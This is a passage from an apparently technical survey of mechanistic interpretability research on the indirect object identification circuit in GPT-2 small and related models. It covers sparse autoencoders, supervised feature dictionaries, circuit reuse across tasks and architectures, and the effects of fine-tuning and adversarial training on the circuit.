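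Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that does not rely on a published explanation of the heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchanged the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it copies, and used the size of the change as a distance between the heads. They then calculated a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to their own class than to others. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings and an average of 0.03 for the agent's classes. This gives the published classification modest support.

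Researchers can also test agents on circuits deliberately trained into a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does this with models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits.

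## Dictionary features tested on this task

Many heads have several roles, although the published circuit gives each only one. Kissane and colleagues found that backup name mover 10.2 also copies digits from earlier in a text and predicts the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. When they ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time on prompts written for each role, ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most in both cases. Several heads can also share one role. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into functional parts and finds that a part usually spans more than one head.

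For these reasons, some researchers describe the IOI circuit in terms of features, such as "the indirect object is Mary", instead of heads.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation **a** in two steps. It first calculates a strength for each of its features:

**f** = ReLU(W(**a** − **b**) + **c**)

W, **b** and **c** are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

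**â** = **b** + Σⱼ fⱼ **d**ⱼ

Here **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength, λ Σⱼ fⱼ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

The autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small take the concatenated outputs of a layer's 12 heads, so a feature can draw on several heads. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's induction heads, about 20 features were active at a time. When the researchers searched for features that matter for IOI, they added the reconstruction error back to the autoencoder's output, so the model behaved as usual until they removed a feature.

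This search led them to the role of "and" in the position signal. Their later patching experiments did not use the autoencoder, so the conclusion does not depend on how good the dictionary is. They also note that Ge and colleagues had found features related to "and" on the same task.

### A dictionary built from known variables

Most dictionaries are hard to check because nobody has a list of the features the model uses. IOI is an exception because earlier work had shown that the circuit mainly depends on the IO name, the subject's name and the order in which the two first appear. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a dictionary by hand from these three variables and compared learned dictionaries with it. They had earlier described the subspace patching illusion.

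Their "supervised" dictionary approximates the activation on prompt *p* as a sum of four vectors:

**a**(*p*) ≈ **ā** + **u**(IO name) + **u**(subject's name) + **u**(order)

The first vector, **ā**, is the average activation over all IOI prompts. The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object is the average over prompts in which Mary has that role, minus **ā**. The researchers used 20,000 prompts to calculate these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads. If an activation contains no linear information about a variable, the vectors for that variable approach zero as the number of prompts grows.

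They tested approximation in two ways. They replaced the activations with their reconstructions to see whether this preserved the logit difference. They also removed the reconstructions, leaving only the average and the error, to see whether the logit difference fell as much as it does under mean ablation. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests.

### Editing one name

The test of control asks whether a researcher can change one variable and leave the others alone. Suppose we want the model to treat Mike as the indirect object in the example sentence instead of Mary. The edit subtracts one feature and adds another:

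**a**(edited) = **a** − **u**(IO = Mary) + **u**(IO = Mike)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary head whose output has only two numbers.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Average output over all prompts | (1, 1) |
| Average when Mary is the indirect object | (3, 0.5) |
| Average when Mike is the indirect object | (0, 2.5) |
| Feature for Mary | (2, −0.5) |
| Feature for Mike | (−1, 1.5) |
| Output on the example sentence | (3.2, 0.4) |
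| Output after the edit | (0.2, 2.4) |

The original output differs from Mary's average by (0.2, −0.1), and the edited output differs from Mike's average by the same amount. The edit has changed the name and kept the rest of the head's output.

To judge the edit, the researchers also ran the model on "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and inserted the head's real output from that sentence into the original run. Edit accuracy is the proportion of prompts on which the edited output and this real output lead the model to predict the same next word. Editing one head seldom changes the prediction, so the researchers edited groups of heads at once, such as all the name movers and their backups. A successful edit makes the model predict "Mike", although that name is not in the original prompt.

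The supervised edits agreed with the real outputs more than 80% of the time. The test is less informative for the subject's name because changing that name rarely changes the predicted word, so making no edit often scored nearly as well.

### An unexpected effect in head 10.0

Supervised features have clear meanings by construction, so Makelov and colleagues set them a harder test of interpretability. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key:

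score ≈ Σᵢⱼ (**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ) / √64

In name mover 10.0, most feature pairs contributed almost nothing. As expected, the subject's name in the query reduced attention to that name, and the order features also mattered. The IO name in the query also reduced attention to the IO name, which is the correct answer. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 write the IO name at END one layer earlier, where 10.0 reads it. Because both names are inhibited, head 10.0 effectively relies on order to choose between them. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 did not show this effect.

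This may explain why Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu later found that head 10.0 contributes slightly more when the other two name movers contribute less. Descriptions of whole heads don't show the difference because they put all three in one class.

### Learned dictionaries on the same tests

A learned dictionary has no feature labelled "Mary", so the researchers used a search algorithm to choose a few features to remove and add. The algorithm chose the changes that brought the activation closest to the model's actual activation on the altered prompt, and the chosen features could differ between prompts.

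Such a search could succeed by overwriting the entire activation. With 216 names, there are about 93,000 combinations of IO name, subject's name and order. A dictionary with one feature for each combination could make any edit with a single swap, but it would not have separated the variables at all. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The weight of feature *j* is

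fⱼ **d**ⱼ · (**â** − **b**) / ‖**â** − **b**‖²

The weights of all the active features add up to 1, so an edit that removes a total weight near 1 discards nearly everything.

The table shows the results for control in the 2024 paper. An "ordinary" autoencoder is one trained with the penalty described above.

| Dictionary | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | IOI prompts with known variables | Over 80% accuracy with one feature removed and one added |
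| Ordinary autoencoder | IOI prompts | Could edit the order and, to a small extent, the IO name, but needed more features |
| Ordinary autoencoder | Web text | Often needed 32 or more features, and sometimes discarded almost the whole activation |
| Autoencoder with random, frozen directions | IOI prompts | About as poor as the autoencoder trained on web text |

The last two rows show the worst result for dictionaries trained on general text, whose learned directions were no more useful on this test than random directions fitted to IOI prompts.

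In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), the researchers called their first comparison unfair to the autoencoders trained on IOI because they had not tuned them for the test. After they improved the training and tried "gated" autoencoders, a newer design, swapping only two features worked almost as well as a supervised edit. However, they had chosen the training settings that brought edited activations closest to the real ones, which is very similar to what the test measures.

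This objection applies less to their results for top-k autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each activation. The researchers fixed *k* at 3 to match the supervised dictionary and used only the last stage of training. Even so, top-k autoencoders beat gated ones in most comparisons. In the published version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe both designs as competitive with supervised features.

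That conclusion applies to dictionaries trained on IOI prompts, which vary in only a few ways. A general dictionary might not control the circuit as precisely. The published paper also tests top-k autoencoders trained on a broader set of children's stories, using a different small model and a task about animals and sports. In that test, changing up to eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised features.

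The learned features were often easy to describe. To score a description, the researchers used precision, the proportion of prompts activating the feature that fit the description, and recall, the proportion of fitting prompts that activate it. These combine into

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Mary is the indirect object in 100 prompts, and a feature is active on 80 prompts, including 60 of those 100. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F₁ is 0.67. Many features had an F₁ above 0.8 for at least one description. This standard was fairly lenient, because a description could be a set of up to ten names, or thirty for dictionaries trained on web text, and trying many sets makes a good fit more likely.

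A feature can fit its label well and still have little effect, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found with the feature most associated with the model's failures. To account for this, Makelov and colleagues tested the effect of their labelled features as a group. For autoencoders trained on IOI, keeping only features with an F₁ of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

### Features that training hides or splits

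The queries of head 10.0 contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Ordinary autoencoders nevertheless found far more features for the indirect object than for the subject. At the best penalty setting, 81% to 85% of names had a matching feature for the indirect object, compared with 5% to 10% for the subject.

The supervised vectors for the IO name are slightly longer than those for the subject's name, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was enough to keep the autoencoders from learning features for the subject's name. They subtracted part of the IO vectors from the activations and trained new autoencoders. The more they subtracted, the more features they found for the subject's name. A variable's absence from a learned dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the variable.

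Name order had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the autoencoders often divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of prompts with the same name order, and the groups had no clear meaning. The features were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an autoencoder with many arbitrary features could achieve a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster. Training can therefore favour splitting even when a person would find two features a better description of the data.

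### Judging a dictionary by chosen variables

People chose the three variables, and the model may divide the information differently, a risk that Makelov and colleagues note. One dictionary might represent a name as a gender plus a small correction. Another might use features for pairs of names, so that "Mary or Anna" and "Mary or Lisa" together identify Mary. Neither dictionary would contain an obvious feature for Mary, but a researcher could still use either to change the name.

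This is why the main test of control ignores what the features mean, though it limits how many features an edit may change and compares each edit with a prompt in which only the chosen variables differ. The follow-up post contains a hint that ignoring meaning matters, since gated autoencoders made better edits than ordinary ones even though their features were somewhat less similar to the supervised features. The researchers suggest that the gated autoencoders may have found real structure that the supervised dictionary lacks.

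The variables are not arbitrary, however. When the researchers instead described each prompt by its first, second and third names, the resulting dictionary approximated the model poorly. When they gave each name a different vector for each order, the new vectors largely reproduced the original ones. The objection also doesn't explain all of the general dictionaries' failures, since they did badly on approximation too, and that test doesn't use the variables.

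The finding about "and" shows a different weakness. All three templates in the study join the two names with "and", so the first name always comes before "and". The supervised vector for order could therefore contain the signal that Kissane and colleagues found, and a learned feature for "this name followed 'and'" would count as a feature for order. The test would not penalise a dictionary for learning this feature, but it also would not reveal that the feature depends on "and" rather than on order, which took prompts with a different joining word to show.

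### From features to weights

The IOI circuit works largely by changing where heads attend, so knowing what each head writes is not enough to explain it. Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another, usually omit these changes in attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using sparse features, and holds the attention patterns fixed. Such a graph could show a name mover copying "Mary" but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Kissane and colleagues also hold attention fixed when they trace features from layer to layer.

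Cao and colleagues address attention through their weight components. With 6,144 components for each of 72 weight matrices, a matrix W acts on an input **x** as

W**x** ≈ Σ gₖ **u**ₖ(**v**ₖ · **x**)

Component *k* reads along **v**ₖ and writes along **u**ₖ. The gate gₖ is 1 when the activation feature tied to the component is active, and 0 otherwise. The researchers looked for the query and key components that contribute most to the attention between a given pair of tokens, then deleted those components from the weights.

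In S-inhibition head 8.6, an important query component is active on prepositions such as the final "to". The key component paired with it is active on names and pronouns, and more strongly on repeated ones. Deleting the pair greatly reduced the head's attention to the second "John". This partly explains why S-inhibition heads attend to S2, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. It does not explain why they would attend more to a second "John" than to a second "Mary" when both names repeat, since both should activate the key component.

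The components for induction head 5.5 are less specific. One is active on names and the other on tokens that follow names, and deleting them removed the induction pattern. But in "Mary and John went", both "and" and "went" follow a name, so these two components alone cannot explain why the second "John" attends to "went". Cao and colleagues say they found no component for "the token after John" and suggest that a larger dictionary might contain one. Duplicate-token head 3.0 does have a component active mainly on "John", and deleting it weakened the match between the two mentions.

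These experiments use one sentence and measure how the deletions change attention, not how they change the model's answer. In the output of head 8.6, the component with the largest estimated effect on the logit difference seems to promote female pronouns. A signal about gender could help the model choose the right answer, "Mary", over "John" in this sentence, but it could not help the model choose between "Mary" and "Anna".

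## The same mechanism in other tasks and models

Researchers who report "the same mechanism" elsewhere can mean that a model uses the same heads for another task, that another model contains the same kinds of heads, or that a model follows the same algorithm using different parts. Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the other two.

### The Colored Objects task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same heads in a second task, Colored Objects. A prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour one of them is. Each prompt starts with a solved example so that the model answers with a colour. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. It always answered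 with one of the three colours in the prompt but was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

They traced the circuits for both tasks with path patching. For Colored Objects, they found three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "pencil" match it to the first.
2. "Content gatherer" heads at the last token read from the question which object it is about, and change the queries of the mover heads.
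3. The mover heads attend to the colours and copy them into the prediction.

Largely the same heads carry out the matching and the copying in IOI. Between those steps, S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, whereas content gatherers signal which colour to choose. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

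Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other. These counts cover the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Merullo and colleagues chose that cut-off because it was just wide enough to include the heads they had identified for both tasks, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

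The overlap is not always high. They also traced the circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and only three of its 18 components were also in the IOI circuit.

### Forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong answers

The inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects but do not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, and patching them improved the logit difference slightly. The negative mover, head 19.1, attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

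Merullo and colleagues tested what would happen if these heads attended to the right places. On each prompt, they forced inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 and the negative mover to split their attention at the last token equally between the two wrong colours, without changing the model's weights.

| Heads whose attention they set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative mover | 78.1% |
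| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to set the attention, so 93.7% does not measure what the model could achieve without help. The gain from the negative mover is especially unsurprising, because this head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The effect on the mover heads is better evidence of a shared mechanism. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The negative mover is in layer 19 and the main mover heads are in layers 15 to 19, so the negative mover cannot have changed where they attend. The inhibition heads must have shifted their attention, as they do in IOI.

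Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 medium cannot use its inhibition heads this way unaided because information about which object matters may not be ready before the inhibition heads run. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

### GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at IOI in GPT-2 medium. They found that, as in GPT-2 small, few heads affect the logits directly, but some of these heads don't attend to the two names. Merullo and colleagues later found that GPT-2 medium has all the main kinds of head from the original circuit.

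The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name. GPT-2 medium has a head of the same kind, 19.1, but it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name, which favors the right answer. By the path patching measure, it is the most important head that acts directly on the logits in GPT-2 medium.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models each saved at 154 points in training. They used an automated method to find IOI circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, then examined the heads with path patching. The smallest model never learned the task. In the others, name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the model improved on IOI or just before.

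Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 had become a name mover by 4 billion training tokens but suddenly stopped behaving like one at 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and performance stayed stable.

To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each proposed connection contributes:

share = effect of ablating the proposed senders / effect of ablating all possible senders

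Each share is the ratio of two effects that pass through the same receiving heads. For example, if ablating what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating what all earlier heads send them lowers it by 2, the share is 60%. The shares were generally above 50% and changed little after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. The name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer.

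Unlike GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger Pythia models did. The copy suppression heads also differed from those in GPT-2 small by helping with the task, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, so the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already favoured "Mary" by then, which may be why similar heads suppress the right answer.

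These results are good evidence that Pythia models contain similar kinds of heads with similar connections. They are weaker evidence for the three-step algorithm, because the tests only measure whether one class of heads affects another, and they use ordinary IOI prompts, on which other rules would give the same answers. The Pythia models also share their training data and much of their design, which may explain some of the consistency between sizes.

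### English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared IOI in English and Chinese, where the sentences have almost the same structure. They started with BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model that preferred the right name on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

For each head, they counted how often its contribution passed a fixed threshold on 50 prompts in each language. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an English task about past-tense verbs and found a correlation of 0.48. Some heads are evidently active in many tasks, but that does not explain all of the overlap. Path patching and tests of individual heads also found mostly the same heads in the same roles in both languages.

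BLOOM learned both languages with one set of weights, so this result might not apply to models trained separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture. GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher 99.5% of the time, and CPM did so 84.5% of the time. Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the researchers compared the heads' roles. Both models had duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads, connected in much the same way.

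CPM, a Chinese model, had a copy suppression head instead of negative name movers. This head read directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowered the logit of the repeated name, so the model could use the repetition without the S-inhibition heads as well as through them.

This comparison is stronger evidence of convergence than the similarities between Pythia models, because the two models were trained on different text. But the two models share an architecture, and the researchers knew from the original circuit what they might find.

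### Qwen, Gemma and OLMo

Researchers studying newer models have mostly examined how concentrated the circuit is, or whether heads that resemble those in GPT-2 small's circuit matter. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most damage, until the logit difference had fallen by at least 80%.

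| Model | Original logit difference | Largest drop from one removal | Layer of that head | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.389 | 0.772 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.368 | 1.860 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing one set disables more of the model than removing one head from Pythia. He acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods, and that he could not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of architecture.

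The results do not show that Qwen performs IOI with a single head. In the two larger models, the critical head is in the first layer. It could detect a repeated name, as head 0.1 does in GPT-2 small, but it could not use a signal from any earlier head to choose between the names. Removing a single set of keys and values from that layer also lowered accuracy on factual questions by more than 90%, although completing "The capital of France is" does not involve a repeated name. The head may therefore do general processing that many tasks need, much as the first MLP seems to in GPT-2 small. The low starting values are another reason for caution. Pythia-160M started with a logit difference of 0.29, so it barely preferred the right name on these prompts.

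In Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, no single mover head stands out. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, used IOI for comparison. The researchers swapped the roles of the two names and ranked heads by how much of the resulting change in the logit difference each accounted for. The strongest head accounted for only 27%, and three of the top ten had a copy score of zero. The researchers concluded that many heads contribute to the task. Three of the ten also helped select an answer in the conditional task, so these may be general-purpose heads like the movers in GPT-2 medium.

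Finding a head with the right attention pattern does not show that the model depends on it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the familiar classes of heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In one test, removing the heads that looked like name movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing them together with the heads that looked like S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, to 37.6%, and changed the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points.

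The paper describes the apparent name movers as correlates of the behaviour rather than causes. That conclusion is too strong if it rests on removing only those heads. The same test in GPT-2 small would make the name movers look almost irrelevant, because other heads make up for almost all of the loss. The joint removal shows that the later heads matter in some combination, and the paper also describes them as a redundant pathway that can drive the prediction. The damage from removing previous-token heads is also hard to interpret, since a model needs information about preceding words for far more than IOI.

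The three models also differed from one another. OLMo relied on late heads that attend to the subject. In OLMoE, the name movers mainly determined which name ranked first, and the S-inhibition heads mainly affected the size of its lead. A test that recorded only the top answer would have missed the effect of the S-inhibition heads.

### Mamba, a model without attention heads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 370-million-parameter model with no attention heads at all. Mamba is a state space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In simplified form, each layer computes

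*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ + *Dx*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input at token *t*, *h*ₜ is the memory and *y*ₜ is the output. *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the current token, so some tokens can change the memory more than others. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token's input with those of the previous two tokens.

The researchers found prompts with two names too easy to be informative, so they used three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, so the answer is "Lucas". Mamba got about 96% of these prompts right.

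To find where the model moves information between tokens, they replaced the inputs to every layer's convolution with values from altered prompts. They then restored layers one at a time, starting with the most helpful, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of layers they found included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first.

In layer 39, the convolution moves information about each name to the next token, and the layer then carries it to the end of the prompt. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso edited that information by subtracting the average vector for one name and adding the average for another, which made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time.

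Averaged vectors from the first three names were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in place of the fourth and fifth. The convolution in layer 39 cannot explain this, because it reaches back only two tokens and both the third and the fifth names follow "and". An earlier layer must have added something to the later mentions, perhaps a record that the name has already occurred or that it is in the second sentence. These prompts cannot separate the two, because every name in the second sentence is a repeat.

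Mamba moves names forward by one token, which resembles what the previous-token heads do in GPT-2 small. The researchers did not know why it does this, what the layers before 39 contribute, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name. The study shows that patching methods work on a very different architecture, but it is too incomplete to show that Mamba follows the same algorithm as GPT-2.

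### Models trained only on this task

A transformer can perform IOI with far fewer parts than any of these models. Adhikari trained a one-layer model on a symbolic version of the task. It has two attention heads, no MLPs and no layer norm, and it makes no mistakes. He found that one head forms an "additive" part of the circuit and the other a "contrastive" part.

Two heads could divide the work in this way if, for example, one copied the first two names equally and the other lowered the score of the last name mentioned.

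| | Mary | John | Names not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The total favours "Mary", but neither head has detected a repetition. This works because the last name in the prompt is always the wrong answer. Adhikari's trained heads may combine their outputs differently, but the example shows why perfect accuracy does not prove that a small model uses the three-step algorithm.

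Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which performed about as well. It combines information mainly through queries and keys, so the first head affects where the second one attends. This is closer to how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers in GPT-2 small.

Researchers can use small models like these to find which parts are sufficient for a task, and can inspect every weight to check an explanation. But they cannot tell from these models which solution a pretrained model uses. A model trained only on IOI may never develop the backup heads and copy suppression that complicate the circuit in GPT-2.

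### Fine-tuning on the task

Further training can also change an existing circuit. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). At several points, they used the original manual method to search for the circuit again.

| Epochs | Model's logit difference | New circuit's logit difference | Part due to added components |
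|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

Most of the improvement came from heads that were already in the circuit. For example, name mover 9.9 attended less to the subject after training. More heads also took on existing roles. After three epochs, backup head 10.10 behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Chhabra and colleagues found no new kinds of mechanism.

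The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they lower the score of the right answer. Copy suppression could explain this, because the negative heads would suppress "Mary" more when the model predicted it more strongly, even if their own weights stayed the same.

The researchers then trained the original model on sentences with wrong endings. When every sentence ended with the subject's name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. The name movers now copied the subject, the negative name movers suppressed it, and removing the S-inhibition heads had little effect. The change in the negative heads surprised Chhabra and colleagues, but it is what we would expect from copy suppression, since the model now predicted the subject's name.

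In another version, sentences ended with a random name that had not appeared before. After three epochs, the model gave "Mary" a logit of 21.70 on a prompt about John and Mary, barely above "Elizabeth" at 21.40. The S-inhibition heads had begun to suppress attention to both names in the prompt. The model would still have passed a behavioural test by answering "Mary", though the mechanism had largely broken down.

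Retraining either damaged model on ordinary IOI sentences restored a circuit like the original but with stronger effects. The damage evidently left intact whatever makes this solution easy for GPT-2 small to learn. The experiments cover only this model, though the researchers saw a similar pattern on the task about years.

### Adversarial training and circuit size

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens of general web text, once in the standard way and once with adversarial training. In the adversarial run, he repeatedly adjusted the token embeddings, within a small limit, to worsen the model's predictions, and trained the model to predict well despite this. Both models still preferred the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts.

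He then used EAP-IG to rank the edges in each model and recorded how many it took to reach a given level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at the 70% threshold, but at 95% it needs about half of its 32,491 edges, eight times as many as the adversarially trained model. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the counts are upper limits, and models with equal counts may still differ slightly. The gap at 90% and 95% also appeared in five other models that he trained adversarially with different settings, and in a pair trained on another collection of web text.

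He had expected that simpler internal representations might go with smaller circuits. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the adversarially trained model's activations more accurately, and 26% fewer of its features were active on IOI prompts, but the model's circuit was not smaller at every threshold.

The gap at high faithfulness may partly reflect how well the search works. EAP-IG relies on gradients, and adversarial training may make a model respond more smoothly to changes in its activations. The method's estimates would then be more accurate, and the search would include fewer unnecessary edges, even if the mechanism were no simpler. Directly measuring the effects of patching in both models would help distinguish these explanations. The edge counts also do not identify the heads involved, so they cannot establish whether adversarial training changes the roles that Wang and colleagues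 described.
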